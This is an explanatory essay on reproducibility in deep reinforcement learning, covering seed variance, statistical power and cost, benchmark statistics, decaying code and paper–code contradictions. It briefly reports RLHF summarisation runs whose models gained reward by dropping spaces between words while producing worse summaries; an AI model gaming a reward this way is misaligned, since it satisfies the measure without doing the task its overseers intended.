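In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested four common baseline algorithms: TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR. In their best-known experiment, they trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times with the same settings but different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two average curves looked like the results of different algorithms. A t-test estimated that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 600 (p = 0.0016).

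That p-value exaggerates how unusual the split was. There are only 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so even the most lopsided division comes up at random one time in 126. The p-value may be so small because the test covered the whole learning curve, whose neighbouring points aren't independent. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but a single split isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

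*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) had already reported a split with exactly the same test values. The two papers share several authors and apparently describe one experiment, so they shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence. Islam and colleagues also split ten runs on Hopper and found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.18). They pointed out that one popular code library included a tool for finding the best random seed. In early 2018, the researcher Alex Irpan published an essay titled *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*.

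Henderson and colleagues also compared the four algorithms on four simulated robots, with five runs each. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664–6,574) | 3,888 (2,288–5,131) | 1,255 (999–1,464) | 3,043 (1,920–4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607–2,370) | 2,546 (1,875–3,217) | 2,965 (2,854–3,076) | 2,715 (2,589–2,847) |
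| Walker2d | 1,582 (901–2,174) | 2,285 (1,246–3,235) | 3,072 (2,957–3,183) | 2,926 (2,514–3,361) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21–46) | 50 (42–55) | 214 (141–287) | 107 (101–118) |

DDPG has the highest average on HalfCheetah and the lowest on the other three tasks, so a researcher who tested only on HalfCheetah would recommend the wrong algorithm for the rest. Even its lead over ACKTR on HalfCheetah could be luck (p = 0.10). The return also doesn't always show what the agent is doing. On Swimmer, a robot that curls up and flails without really swimming can get a return of about 130.

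The choice of code mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Henderson and colleagues ran the original TRPO program and versions from two libraries, rllab and OpenAI Baselines, with the same policy network and nearly the same settings. The three programs averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, and 2,674, 1,303 and 2,828 on Hopper. The program that scored lowest on HalfCheetah therefore scored highest on Hopper. Seeds alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 1,939 and 205, which is about six times its standard error.

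Settings could matter even more. PPO averaged 2,201 on HalfCheetah with two layers of 64 units in its policy network, but −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units and everything else unchanged. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the larger network needs a different clipping limit or learning rate, so somebody who changed only the network could wrongly conclude that PPO doesn't work.

### What it costs to be sure

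A setting like Rahtz's, which trained successfully about one time in three, has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs. Eight runs raise that chance above 95%. At about $5 a run, it costs about $40 to find out whether a program can work at all.

Finding out whether the program works reliably costs more. Three successes in three tries are weak evidence, because a program that succeeds only 37% of the time has a 5% chance of producing them. To rule out every success rate below 90% with 95% confidence, you need 29 successes in a row, which cost $145.

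Comparing two methods by their average scores takes a different calculation. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the true gap between the methods. Then

runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance, called the test's power, of detecting one that does. If the gap equals one standard deviation, the formula gives 15.7. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models with RL, rounds this up to 16. A t-test needs about 17 because it also estimates σ from the runs.

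| True gap, in standard deviations | Runs per method | Price for both methods at $5 a run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | about 3 | $30 |
| 2 | about 5 | $50 |
| 1 | about 17 | $170 |
| 0.5 | about 63 | $630 |
| 0.25 | about 250 | $2,500 |

Detecting a gap half as large costs four times as much. If each run takes ten hours on one machine, the $170 comparison takes two weeks and the $630 comparison takes more than seven weeks.

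In one pair of DDPG variants on HalfCheetah, described below, the standard deviation was about 1,200 points and the weaker variant averaged about 3,500. A 10% improvement on that average would be about 0.3 standard deviations and take about 175 runs per method to detect. Many published improvements are no larger than 10%.

*Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning*, a set of university lecture slides, describes 15 seeds as generally sufficient. That is reasonable for gaps of about one standard deviation, but not for small improvements. The slides also mention AdaStop, a procedure that adds one seed at a time until the difference is clear, so an obvious difference needs fewer seeds. Repeating an ordinary t-test after each new seed is risky because every test is another chance of a false positive. AdaStop's thresholds account for the repeated testing.

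The formula also assumes that scores cluster around their average, and RL scores often don't. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes using a language model to design RL algorithms and testing one on MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill. Each run either solved the task and scored about −130, or failed and scored exactly −200. The first three seeds averaged −178.6 because two of them failed. All ten seeds averaged −144.9 because eight solved the task. If the true success rate is 80%, at least two of three runs will fail about 10% of the time.

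### How Colas and colleagues caught a false alarm

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) opens by comparing two sets of five runs on HalfCheetah, both produced by the same DDPG code. Two tests nevertheless found a significant difference between them. Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs with replacement to see how much the average moves, put one set's advantage between 259 and 1,564 points.

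They then measured how often this happens, which Henderson's single split couldn't show. From 42 runs of one DDPG variant, they repeatedly drew two random groups and tested whether the groups differed. Because all the runs used the same algorithm, any significant difference was a false alarm. With five runs per group, Welch's test gave a false alarm slightly more than 5% of the time and the bootstrap about 10%. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test and advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

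"How Many Random Seeds?" (Colas et al., 2018) shows how to use power analysis to calculate, before running an experiment, how many runs it needs. The paper demonstrates the method on two variants of DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network's parameters.

1. They ran each variant five times. The averages were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. Welch's test gave p = 0.1, which isn't significant.
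2. They calculated the chance of missing a true gap as large as the observed one. It was 51% with five runs per variant and 19% with ten.
3. They ran the comparison with ten runs each. The averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the p-value fell to 0.0037.

A researcher who had only the first five runs might have wrongly reported that the kind of noise makes no difference. The test had a 51% chance of missing the gap with that few runs, so failing to find it was not good evidence that there was no gap.

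The weak point of the method is the pilot study. A pilot of five runs underestimates the standard deviation on average, sometimes badly. If the estimate is 40% too low, Colas and colleagues' calculation gives seven runs per method to detect a gap of 0.9 standard deviations, when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which for two methods would cost $200 at $5 a run, more than the $170 comparison the pilot is meant to plan. A small project would probably do better to estimate the standard deviation from someone else's published runs on the same task, then add a few runs for safety.

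### Averages over many games

Researchers usually test Atari agents on a set of games, which gives them more scores but also more ways to summarise them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) studies Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows the agent only 100,000 steps of play in each. Researchers using the benchmark normally rescaled each game's score so that random play counted as 0 and a human tester's score as 1, averaged the results over runs, and reported the median across games.

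The median depends only on the one or two games in the middle, so it varies a lot when there are few runs. For an algorithm called SPR, the median from five runs differed from the median from 100 runs by 0.03, while SPR's average improvement over an earlier algorithm, DrQ, was only 0.08. Agarwal and colleagues found that a trustworthy median takes 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that RL researchers commonly believed were enough. Each run trains one agent on each of the 26 games, so 50 to 100 runs require 1,300 to 2,600 trained agents per algorithm.

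"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposed the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.7. The mean is 1.0, although only one score is above it. The median is 0.4 and uses just the two middle scores. The interquartile mean averages 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives 0.5. One extreme score can't dominate it, and it uses more of the data than the median.

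They also recommend reporting an interval around this number, computed with a bootstrap that resamples the runs separately within each game. Three runs on each of 26 games give 78 scores, so the interval for the whole benchmark can be informative even though three runs reveal little about any single game. This helps only projects that can train on many games.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that several well-known improvements vanished or reversed when Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to Atari 100k. Some papers had also taken the highest score an agent reached during training, or the best of several runs, and compared it with ordinary averages. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the method's true mean, so this comparison can produce a wide gap between two identical algorithms.

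The interquartile mean can hide failed runs. In the MountainCar example, two of the ten runs failed completely. Dropping the two lowest and two highest scores removes both failures and gives a mean of about −130, as if the program always worked. Small reward-learning projects, where complete failures are common, should also report the share of successful runs.

Even with good statistics, ranking algorithms can require an impractical number of runs. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) reports that reliably identifying the best algorithm can take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm and environment. It proposes experiments that test how an algorithm behaves, instead of more competitions for the highest score.

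### How many runs papers report

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs in seven works on algorithms of this kind. Most used three or five, one gave a range of three to nine, and two reported only their best runs.

There doesn't seem to be a similar count for 2025 or 2026, so it's hard to say how much practice has improved. Recent papers vary a lot. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for RL with safety constraints, uses ten seeds for its main results and 20 to check how many are needed. Gou and Lu used three for each fault, and Hundal and colleagues used five for each game. *Focal Reward* (2026), which trains language models, averages over repeated evaluations but doesn't repeat all of its training runs with new seeds, because full training costs too much. *RoboSeed* (2026) audited several large robot-control models, most of them trained by imitation, and found none with complete results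 from three training seeds. These are only examples, but they suggest the number of seeds still depends mainly on how much a run costs.

### What three runs can support

A project limited to three runs can still show that something is possible. If one run of a rewritten DRLHP learns to play Pong, and test games confirm it, that run is enough to show that the code can learn Pong, but any claim about how often it learns needs more seeds.

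A large effect can be detected with few runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory in small grid worlds. For its task, it reports that detecting a 20-percentage-point gap in success rate takes three seeds, a 10-point gap takes 11, and a 5-point gap takes 43.

But three runs are too few to establish that an effect is large compared with the spread. The 95% interval for a standard deviation measured from three runs goes from about half the measured value to six times it. On the *CRAX* tasks, the 95% interval around a three-seed average was about ±40% of the average, and the order of the methods was unclear for most of training. With five seeds, the interval was ±22%.

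A small sample also distorts the gaps that pass the significance test. With three runs per method, a gap has to be about 2.3 times the measured standard deviation to count as significant. If the true gap is one standard deviation, the measured gap passes only about 16% of the time, usually because it is larger than the true gap or the measured standard deviation is too small. A project that publishes only its significant results will therefore publish exaggerated gaps.

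Pass-or-fail results need even more runs. Suppose a new method learns the task in all three of its runs and the old one in none. If the methods were equally good and any three of the six runs were equally likely to succeed, one method would get all three successes one time in ten, which is too often to meet the usual 5% threshold. With four runs each, the chance of such a split falls to one in 35, which meets it. The extra pair of runs costs $10 and may be the best value in the experiment. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. *Memory or a Clock?* estimates that detecting a 10-point difference in the share of seeds that learn takes 93 seeds, compared with 11 for the same difference in final success.

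With three runs, it's best to report all three scores instead of an average with an error bar, and to state how many other runs were started and left out. Readers can then see whether a method scored 19, 18 and 20 or 20, 20 and −21, and can combine the scores with those from other people's runs. To compare two methods, switching to a smaller task usually helps more than analyzing three Pong runs further. A ten-hour run takes as long as 120 five-minute runs, or about 60 per method. That is enough to detect a gap of roughly half a standard deviation on the small task, though it wouldn't show whether the gap also exists in Pong.

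## What happens to the code of older papers?

Running a program with more seeds is possible only while the program still works. A research program usually combines its authors' own code with other people's software, including a framework that does the neural-network arithmetic, a library of environments, and a graphics card driver. All of these keep changing after the paper comes out, so a program can stop working even though nobody has changed its own code.

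### How a program stops working

Ho and Ermon's code for GAIL needs Theano, an early framework that its developers have abandoned. Fu's code for AIRL needs the first version of TensorFlow, which Google has replaced with a largely incompatible second version. You can usually install the old framework next to the new one, but it only works with the graphics cards of its time, because newer cards need newer driver software that it can't use. Keeping old copies of the software therefore helps only as long as somebody still rents out the old hardware.

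Environments go out of date too. Gym was the standard library of RL tasks for years, but according to the notice on its old website, nobody has maintained it since 2022, and it doesn't work with NumPy 2.0, a version of the package that most scientific Python programs use for arithmetic. Its successor, Gymnasium, is a simple replacement only for programs that already use the last version of Gym.

Older programs need changes to run with Gymnasium. In old versions of Gym, the command that starts an episode returned only the first observation. In Gymnasium, it returns the observation paired with extra information, and a program that expects only the observation will usually crash. Developers at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, reported in *Migration to Gymnasium v0.29* that their jobs failed with version 2.0 of Stable-Baselines3, which had moved to Gymnasium, unless they installed an extra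 compatibility package.

Version 1.0 of Gymnasium also changed how it handles several copies of an environment running in parallel, and some users then needed the old way of restarting finished episodes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium*. If a new episode starts one step later than the training code expects, the code can store a step that never happened in the game. Like the logging fault in version 1.3, this raises no error, so it is harder to notice than a crash.

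### OpenAI's 2019 code, four years later

In 2019, OpenAI released the code it had used to train GPT-2 on human preferences. Branwen used it for his poems. In October 2023, Huang and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published a version in PyTorch, a newer framework. They also wanted to run the original to compare it with theirs, and found that it would run on only one kind of machine.

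| Graphics cards | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| One V100 | ran out of memory, because the program can't process a large batch in smaller portions |
| Eight V100s with 16 GB of memory each | ran out of memory |
| Eight A100s, a newer model | the old TensorFlow couldn't use them |
| Eight V100s with 32 GB each | worked |

Only Amazon's cloud service offered that last machine, at $31.21 an hour. One training run on a summarisation task took almost four days, partly because the program kept the cards only about 30% busy. That comes to nearly $3,000 for a single run, more than three times what Rahtz spent on his whole project. (Branwen had managed with two cards of his own a few years earlier, so the requirement probably applies to OpenAI's published settings rather than to every use of the code.)

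Some of OpenAI's data had also been lost or corrupted. Huang and colleagues replaced it with similar public datasets and couldn't tell whether this affected performance. So even running the original code no longer exactly repeated the 2019 experiment.

### Matching the learning curves

Huang and colleagues compared the two programs in three steps:

1. They ran OpenAI's program and saved its prompts, the model's responses and the rewards.
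2. They recorded a set of measurements from the first two epochs of training, an epoch being one pass through the batch.
3. They took the same measurements with PyTorch's optimiser in place of TensorFlow's.

If the comparison had covered only the scores at the end of training, many details could have explained a difference. Starting from saved data and stopping after two epochs left far fewer possible causes. The measurements included PPO's ratio of new to old probability, calculated here for each token (a word or part of a word).

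| After two epochs | OpenAI's program | PyTorch's optimiser | Optimiser rewritten to match TensorFlow's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |

Both frameworks have an optimiser called Adam, which divides the recent average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size plus ε, a small constant that prevents division by almost zero. Users can set ε, but the frameworks add it at different points in the calculation. In PyTorch, the effective ε starts below the chosen value and grows towards it. With Adam's usual settings, it is about 3% of that value at the first step.

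Suppose ε is 0.00001 and a weight's first gradient is also 0.00001. PyTorch's version moves the weight by 0.5 times the learning rate and TensorFlow's moves it by 0.03 times, so PyTorch's step is about 16 times as large. If the gradient is 0.01, the steps differ by only 3%. The choice of version therefore matters mainly for weights with tiny gradients.

Both formulas appear in the paper that introduced Adam, so neither version is a bug. They performed about the same with the smallest GPT-2 model, but PyTorch's version made much bigger updates early on with the largest. In one run, the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's choice of words has moved from the original model's, reached 17.5 against a target of 6. Anyone who moved this code to PyTorch and kept all of OpenAI's settings would have changed the experiment without knowing it.

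The frameworks also calculate variance differently by default. For nine rewards evenly spaced from 1.2 to 2.0, TensorFlow gives 0.067 and PyTorch 0.075, because TensorFlow divides by nine and PyTorch by eight.

With a TensorFlow-style Adam, the new program's learning curves were nearly identical to the original program's on two tasks, continuing a text in a positive tone and continuing it in a descriptive style. This is strong evidence that the new program does what the old one does, but weaker evidence for the numbers OpenAI published in 2019, because the curves came from a rerun on partly replaced data.

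### Three details in the code

OpenAI's 2019 paper mentions that the reward model's scores are normalised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. To do this, the program gives the original language model prompts from the dataset, scores its responses, and computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ. From then on it uses

reward = gain × score + bias, with gain = 1/σ and bias = −μ/σ

If the scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, the gain is 0.5 and the bias is −1.5, so a score of 5 becomes a reward of 1. The program sets the gain and bias this way before and after it trains the reward model. The responses always come from the original language model, never from the policy being trained, so a reward of 0 means a text is as good as the original model's average.

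The normalisation helps explain the rule about full stops that slowed Branwen down. For the two style tasks, the model always writes 24 tokens. The program looks for the first full stop from about the 16th token on and cuts the text there. If there isn't one, it replaces the reward model's score with −1. OpenAI called this a crude way to find the end of a sentence, and used it to make the texts easier for people to judge.

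On the normalised scale, −1 is one standard deviation below the original model's average, which is a moderate penalty. Suppose someone copies the rule but leaves out the normalisation, and the raw scores average −5. A reward of −1 is then far above average, so the policy learns never to finish a sentence, even though each line of code looks right on its own.

The third detail is how the program numbers tokens when a prompt contains padding. Prompts differ in length, so the program fills out the short ones with meaningless padding tokens. A language model also receives a position number for every token. For a prompt with one real token and two padding tokens, followed by a three-token response, OpenAI's program numbers the six tokens 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. The response gets positions 1, 2 and 3, as if the padding weren't there. Plain counting would give it positions 3, 4 and 5, and the model would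 assign different probabilities to the same words.

With Hugging Face's software library, the new program has to supply the corrected positions when it calculates probabilities, but not when it generates text, because the library already corrects them during generation. According to a comment in the code, text generation collapsed when the program supplied them at that stage too.

Huang also found what he believes is a bug in the original. Each of the eight parallel processes has its own seed for generating text, but all eight use the same seed to shuffle the prompts.

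### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI's 2019 work also included summarisation, which the Hugging Face team tried but failed to reproduce. OpenAI had reported that its models summarised by copying well-chosen sentences from the original text. In the team's attempt, the reward went up, but the summaries didn't show this behaviour. The team found the training slow and brittle.

In 2024, Huang and a different group of co-authors reproduced a 2020 OpenAI paper on summarising Reddit posts. They wrote all three stages of training from scratch: imitating summaries written by people, fitting a reward model to human comparisons, and training the policy with PPO. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, at 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four seeds for each size. They used a single learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one at each stage.

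Their list of more than 20 details includes some guesses. OpenAI trained for a million episodes, but the dataset has only 116,722 training posts, so Huang and colleagues assumed the program reshuffles the posts and goes through them about 8.6 times. They also suspected that OpenAI gave a fixed reward of −1 to any summary without a token marking its end, much like the full-stop rule of 2019.

That end token can cause a fault without raising an error. Many programs also use it for padding, which training ignores, so the model never learns to end a summary and often keeps writing until it reaches the length limit. Huang and colleagues used separate tokens, and their models learned to stop.

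The larger models did better, as OpenAI had reported. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 63% for the smallest size to 67% and 69% for the two larger ones. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, rated the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries above the human-written ones almost 80% of the time. The two larger sizes also outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released. Because the base models were different and the judge was an AI, these results replicate OpenAI's claim about size but not its exact numbers.

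Two runs of the smallest model reached higher rewards than the other runs, but their KL divergence rose to about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The models had learned to leave out the spaces between words. Huang and colleagues published these failures along with the successes. If they had run only one seed, they might have seen only a failure, or never found out that failure was possible.

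### GAIL, AIRL and a robot ant

Researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) wanted versions of GAIL and AIRL that other people could rely on. CHAI (2019) announced the first version of their library, imitation, which Steven Wang had written mostly in TensorFlow. His colleagues later moved it to PyTorch, and by 2022 it had seven algorithms, including DRLHP. In *IMITATION*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) compared the library with the code people had been using until then.

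| Code | Framework | Time since last change, in 2022 | Share of code covered by automated tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAIL paper | Theano | over 4 years | no tests |
| AIRL paper | TensorFlow 1 | over 4 years | no tests |
| OpenAI Baselines | TensorFlow 1 | over 2.5 years | 49% |
| imitation | PyTorch | under a week | 98% |

Old code matters even to researchers with no interest in old methods, because they usually show that a new method works by comparing it with an established one, such as GAIL. If the only GAIL implementation they can get to run is a poor one, their own method will look better than it is.

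Gleave and colleagues also tested whether their versions work. They trained four of the seven algorithms, GAIL and AIRL among them, with five seeds each on five simulated robots:

| Average return | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |
| Expert | 2,408 | 3,465 | 2,631 | 298 | 2,673 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 3,010 | 2,671 | 294 | 2,643 |
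| AIRL | −110 | 3,444 | 2,675 | 276 | 722 |

GAIL did well on all five. AIRL matched or nearly matched the expert on three, but on Ant, a robot with four legs, it covered only 9% of the distance between random actions and the expert. The AIRL paper had reported good results on an Ant. (It hadn't tested Walker.)

The two teams used different versions of Ant, so the −110 isn't good evidence against the AIRL paper or the library. Fu and colleagues built a custom version. Gleave and colleagues describe theirs as standard, but according to their appendix they changed it too. In their version, the agent always sees the robot's position, and the episode continues when the robot reaches a state that would normally end it, which removes termination bias.

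So AIRL may depend on something about the custom Ant, the library's version may have a bug or unsuitable settings, or the original result may have been fragile. The good scores on three other robots make a major bug such as a reversed sign unlikely, but don't rule out much else. Two more experiments would help. If the library's AIRL learned well on the custom Ant, the environment would probably explain the −110. If Fu's original program failed on the library's Ant, the library's code would probably not be the cause.

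Both experiments have become harder to run. Fu's program needs TensorFlow 1, and someone would have to connect it to a newer environment. The imitation library has supported Gymnasium since October 2023, according to its *Release Notes* (2023). It no longer works with old Gym environments, so an environment built for Gym has to be adapted before the library's AIRL can train on it.

### Who still maintains this code

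Work on Rahtz's DRLHP code continued for a shorter time. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a reproduction of DRLHP under the Berkeley centre's name. It has the same title as Rahtz's and is presumably the refactored version from 2020. The centre created the repository in November 2019 and last changed it on 27 July 2021. The repository has 31 stars (bookmarks by other users) and no open bug reports, so probably few people use it.

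DRLHP itself is still available because somebody reimplemented it. Gleave and colleagues credit Erik Jenner with the first version in the imitation library. Their 2022 benchmark omits DRLHP, so the table above doesn't show how well the reimplementation works.

It is harder to tell whether anyone still maintains the library. In March 2025, *Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which presents a competing library, described imitation as the only well-maintained library CleanIL's developers could find. But imitation's latest release was already two months old. On 31 August 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 95 open issues and no changes since 7 January. Over the past year, users had reported nine problems, one of which was closed, and the maintainers had merged no outside contributions. In 2022, they had approved 103 in six months.

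People were still using the imitation library, which had about 3,900 downloads a month according to Ecosyste.ms' *imitation*. The maintainers hadn't marked the project as closed, and somebody may have resumed work since. Without evidence that work has resumed, anyone who starts a project with the library in 2026 should expect to fix problems alone.

### When the code contradicts the paper

Code can run without errors and still not do what its paper describes. In *ReproBridge*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied 36 papers from that year's ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Only a few are about RL. For each paper, five people independently reran the main results using the authors' code and AI coding assistants. Where the code differed from the paper, they tried to follow the paper.

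| Outcome | Results | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compatible with the published number | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Ran, but gave an incompatible number | 183 | 12.5% |
| Blocked by missing files, software conflicts or defects in the code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

These papers were less than a year old, so age can't explain much of the trouble. The sample was also skewed towards reproducible papers, because Wang and colleagues had already dropped six papers for missing code or other materials.

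They then had AI agents compare each paper's text with its code. The agents reported 238 contradictions, which affected 669 results. That is 46% of the results if the agents checked all 1,463, or 65% if they checked only the 1,029 compatible ones, and it's unclear which they did. The most common contradictions concerned settings, the quantity being optimised, and the data. No person has checked the full list, so some of the findings may be wrong. The comparison also can't show how much each contradiction changes a score.

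Individual mismatches between a paper and its code are easier to judge. One paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its code and 171 saved configuration files use 0.001, so the published numbers probably came from 0.001. In another case, the paper describes minimising a distance, but the code minimises its square. The gradient of a distance is the same size however large the error is, whereas the gradient of its square is 100 times as large for an error of 10 as for an error of 0.1.

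Another program labelled all 10,000 of its test images as the same class and gave no error message. Its loss, a measure of error, was 8.9, while the paper reports 2.3. Sorting the images into their proper classes reduced the loss to 2.29. The authors had probably sorted the images on their own computers and never released that step.

Each number in the results table for SCIQL, an offline RL method, is an average over six criteria and five seeds, but the released code doesn't include the averaging step. One AI agent used a single criterion, a single seed and the wrong column of the output, and got 19.7 instead of 58.6. Another agent, whose instructions explained the missing step, got 55.7.

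### Why authors seldom maintain their code

Older code probably goes unmaintained in part because the upkeep comes after the paper has been accepted. By the time the framework changes, the student who wrote the code may have left for another job. Getting a 2018 program to run on a 2026 GPU can take weeks and rarely leads to a publication.

Other people also benefit. Wang and colleagues had AI agents repair each paper's code and package it with installation steps, scripts to start the experiments and a written guide. Other agents then tried to reproduce the results. Averaged over four AI models, they succeeded 76% of the time with the original code and 93% with the packages.

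Preparing a package cost about $140 per paper in AI fees. With three of the models, the package saved each later user $11 to $18 per paper, so 8 to 13 people would have to rerun the paper to recover the cost. With the fourth and cheapest model, it saved less than $2, so about 76 people would have to rerun the paper. These figures exclude graphics cards and human time. They also exclude the value of the extra successes, which are a better reason to prepare packages than the savings.

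Researchers also have a good reason to leave old code alone. As OpenAI kept improving its PPO program, the scores moved away from those in its paper. After each update, checking that the program still gives the published numbers means training everything again. An unchanged program, with a list of the exact software versions it needs, is a better record of what the authors did, although it will stop running sooner than one that is kept up to date.

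### Rerunning and rewriting

The reason to write new code is that a rerun can't reveal most of these problems. Anyone who reruns the code of the paper with the two learning rates uses 0.001, gets roughly the published score, and has no reason to suspect that the text describes a different experiment. Someone who writes a new program from the text uses 0.0001. If the score is still similar, the result doesn't depend on the discrepancy, and if it isn't, there is a reason to look for the cause.

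Moving code to a different framework also tests it. Rerunning OpenAI's 2019 program could not have shown that its behaviour depends on where TensorFlow adds a small constant.

How much a rewrite tests depends on how much of the original code it copies. Huang and colleagues followed OpenAI's code detail by detail in 2023 because they wanted the curves to match, so their version would probably repeat any mistake in the original that affected the scores. Rahtz worked mainly from the paper, so his success with Pong is better evidence that the published description is sufficient, although he matched fewer of the results. The repaired packages have the same weakness as a close copy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a package can preserve an incorrect assumption and pass it on to everyone who uses it.

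The old program is worth running if it still runs. The Hugging Face team needed its measurements to see that their PyTorch program was updating too aggressively, because the program still trained and improved. A small project can get some of the benefits of both an independent reimplementation and the original code by writing its first version from the paper alone, noting every guess, and only then opening the code. The differences between the guesses and the code give it a short list of things to test.

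## What does a failed or successful reimplementation say about the original claim?

Someone who has finished a reimplementation can compare its score with the published one. There are roughly four possible outcomes:

- The result comes back.
- It comes back only with a detail that the paper didn't report.
- It comes back, but for a different reason than the paper gave.
- It doesn't come back.

A paper usually makes at least three claims: that a program reached a certain score, that the text describes this program, and that the paper's new idea raised the score. A reimplementation's success or failure affects each claim differently.

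| Outcome | Score | Description | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The result comes back | supported | supported, if the new code was written from the text | not tested |
| It needs an unreported detail | supported | incomplete | uncertain |
| It has a different cause | supported | often inaccurate | wrong |
| It doesn't come back | in doubt | in doubt | in doubt |

For example, when Huang and colleagues matched the learning curves of OpenAI's 2019 code, they weren't testing why it works.

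An unreported detail may be ordinary engineering, such as a suitable learning rate, or it may cause most of the improvement that the paper attributes to its new idea. You can find out which by adding the same detail to the older method. On the Hopper task, most of PPO's lead over TRPO disappeared once both algorithms had the same code-level changes.

A result that doesn't come back is the hardest to interpret, as with AIRL's low score on the robot Ant.

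### A gain with the wrong explanation

*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker et al., 2018) examined several methods that had appeared to improve on algorithms like TRPO. These algorithms make actions more likely if they lead to high returns. Returns are noisy, so the program usually subtracts a baseline, a prediction of the return from the current state, and uses the difference instead.

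Suppose an agent goes left or right with equal probability. Going right gives a return of 101 and going left gives 99. A single number controls the choice, and raising it makes going right more likely. To estimate how far to raise it, the algorithm multiplies the return by 0.5 if the agent went right and by −0.5 if it went left. One try therefore gives either 50.5 or −49.5. These average 0.5, which is correct, but each estimate alone is far off. Subtracting a baseline of 100 from the returns leaves 1 and −1, so both tries give exactly 0.5. The baseline removes the noise without adding bias, meaning the average stays correct.

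The newer methods used a baseline that depends on the action as well as the state, which could in principle remove more noise. Subtracting different amounts for different actions shifts the average, so the formula includes a correction term that shifts it back.

Tucker and colleagues split the noise into three parts: the states the agent happens to visit, the actions it happens to choose there, and what happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the noise from the choice of action. When they used plain returns on a simulated humanoid robot, what happened afterwards caused far more noise than the choice of action, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would hardly have helped. With the smoother estimates that most programs use, a perfect one would have helped, but the baselines the networks learned removed no more noise than ordinary ones.

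To learn how the earlier papers had found large improvements, Tucker and colleagues read the code of three of the methods. They found that the code for one of them, Q-Prop, divided the main term by its standard deviation, a common way to keep updates at a steady size, but didn't divide the correction term.

In the example above, suppose the baseline wrongly predicts 97 for going right and correctly predicts 99 for going left. The main term then averages 1 and the correction is −0.5, so the total is still 0.5. If the program divides only the main term by 4, the total becomes 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, and the policy moves towards the worse action.

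The mismatch raised the scores. Over ten seeds, Q-Prop's released code outperformed TRPO on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. When Tucker and colleagues removed the bias by dividing both terms, Q-Prop did about as well as TRPO. The gain was real, but it came from accepting some bias in exchange for less noise, whereas the Q-Prop paper credited a method that was supposed to add no bias.

Anyone who implemented Q-Prop from the paper's text would have built the unbiased version, matched TRPO's performance, and started looking for a bug. Their low score would have been good evidence against the paper's explanation of its results, but it would also have wrongly suggested that the published numbers were false.

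The other two methods had different problems. The paper on Stein control variates reported that its baseline reduced noise by up to six orders of magnitude more than an ordinary one. Tucker and colleagues traced this to a poorly trained value network in the comparison. When they added an ordinary baseline to the same code, it reduced the noise by a similar amount. The robot-control code for the third method, LAX, had two serious faults, and correcting them removed the method's advantage. LAX's other experiments used separate code and weren't affected.

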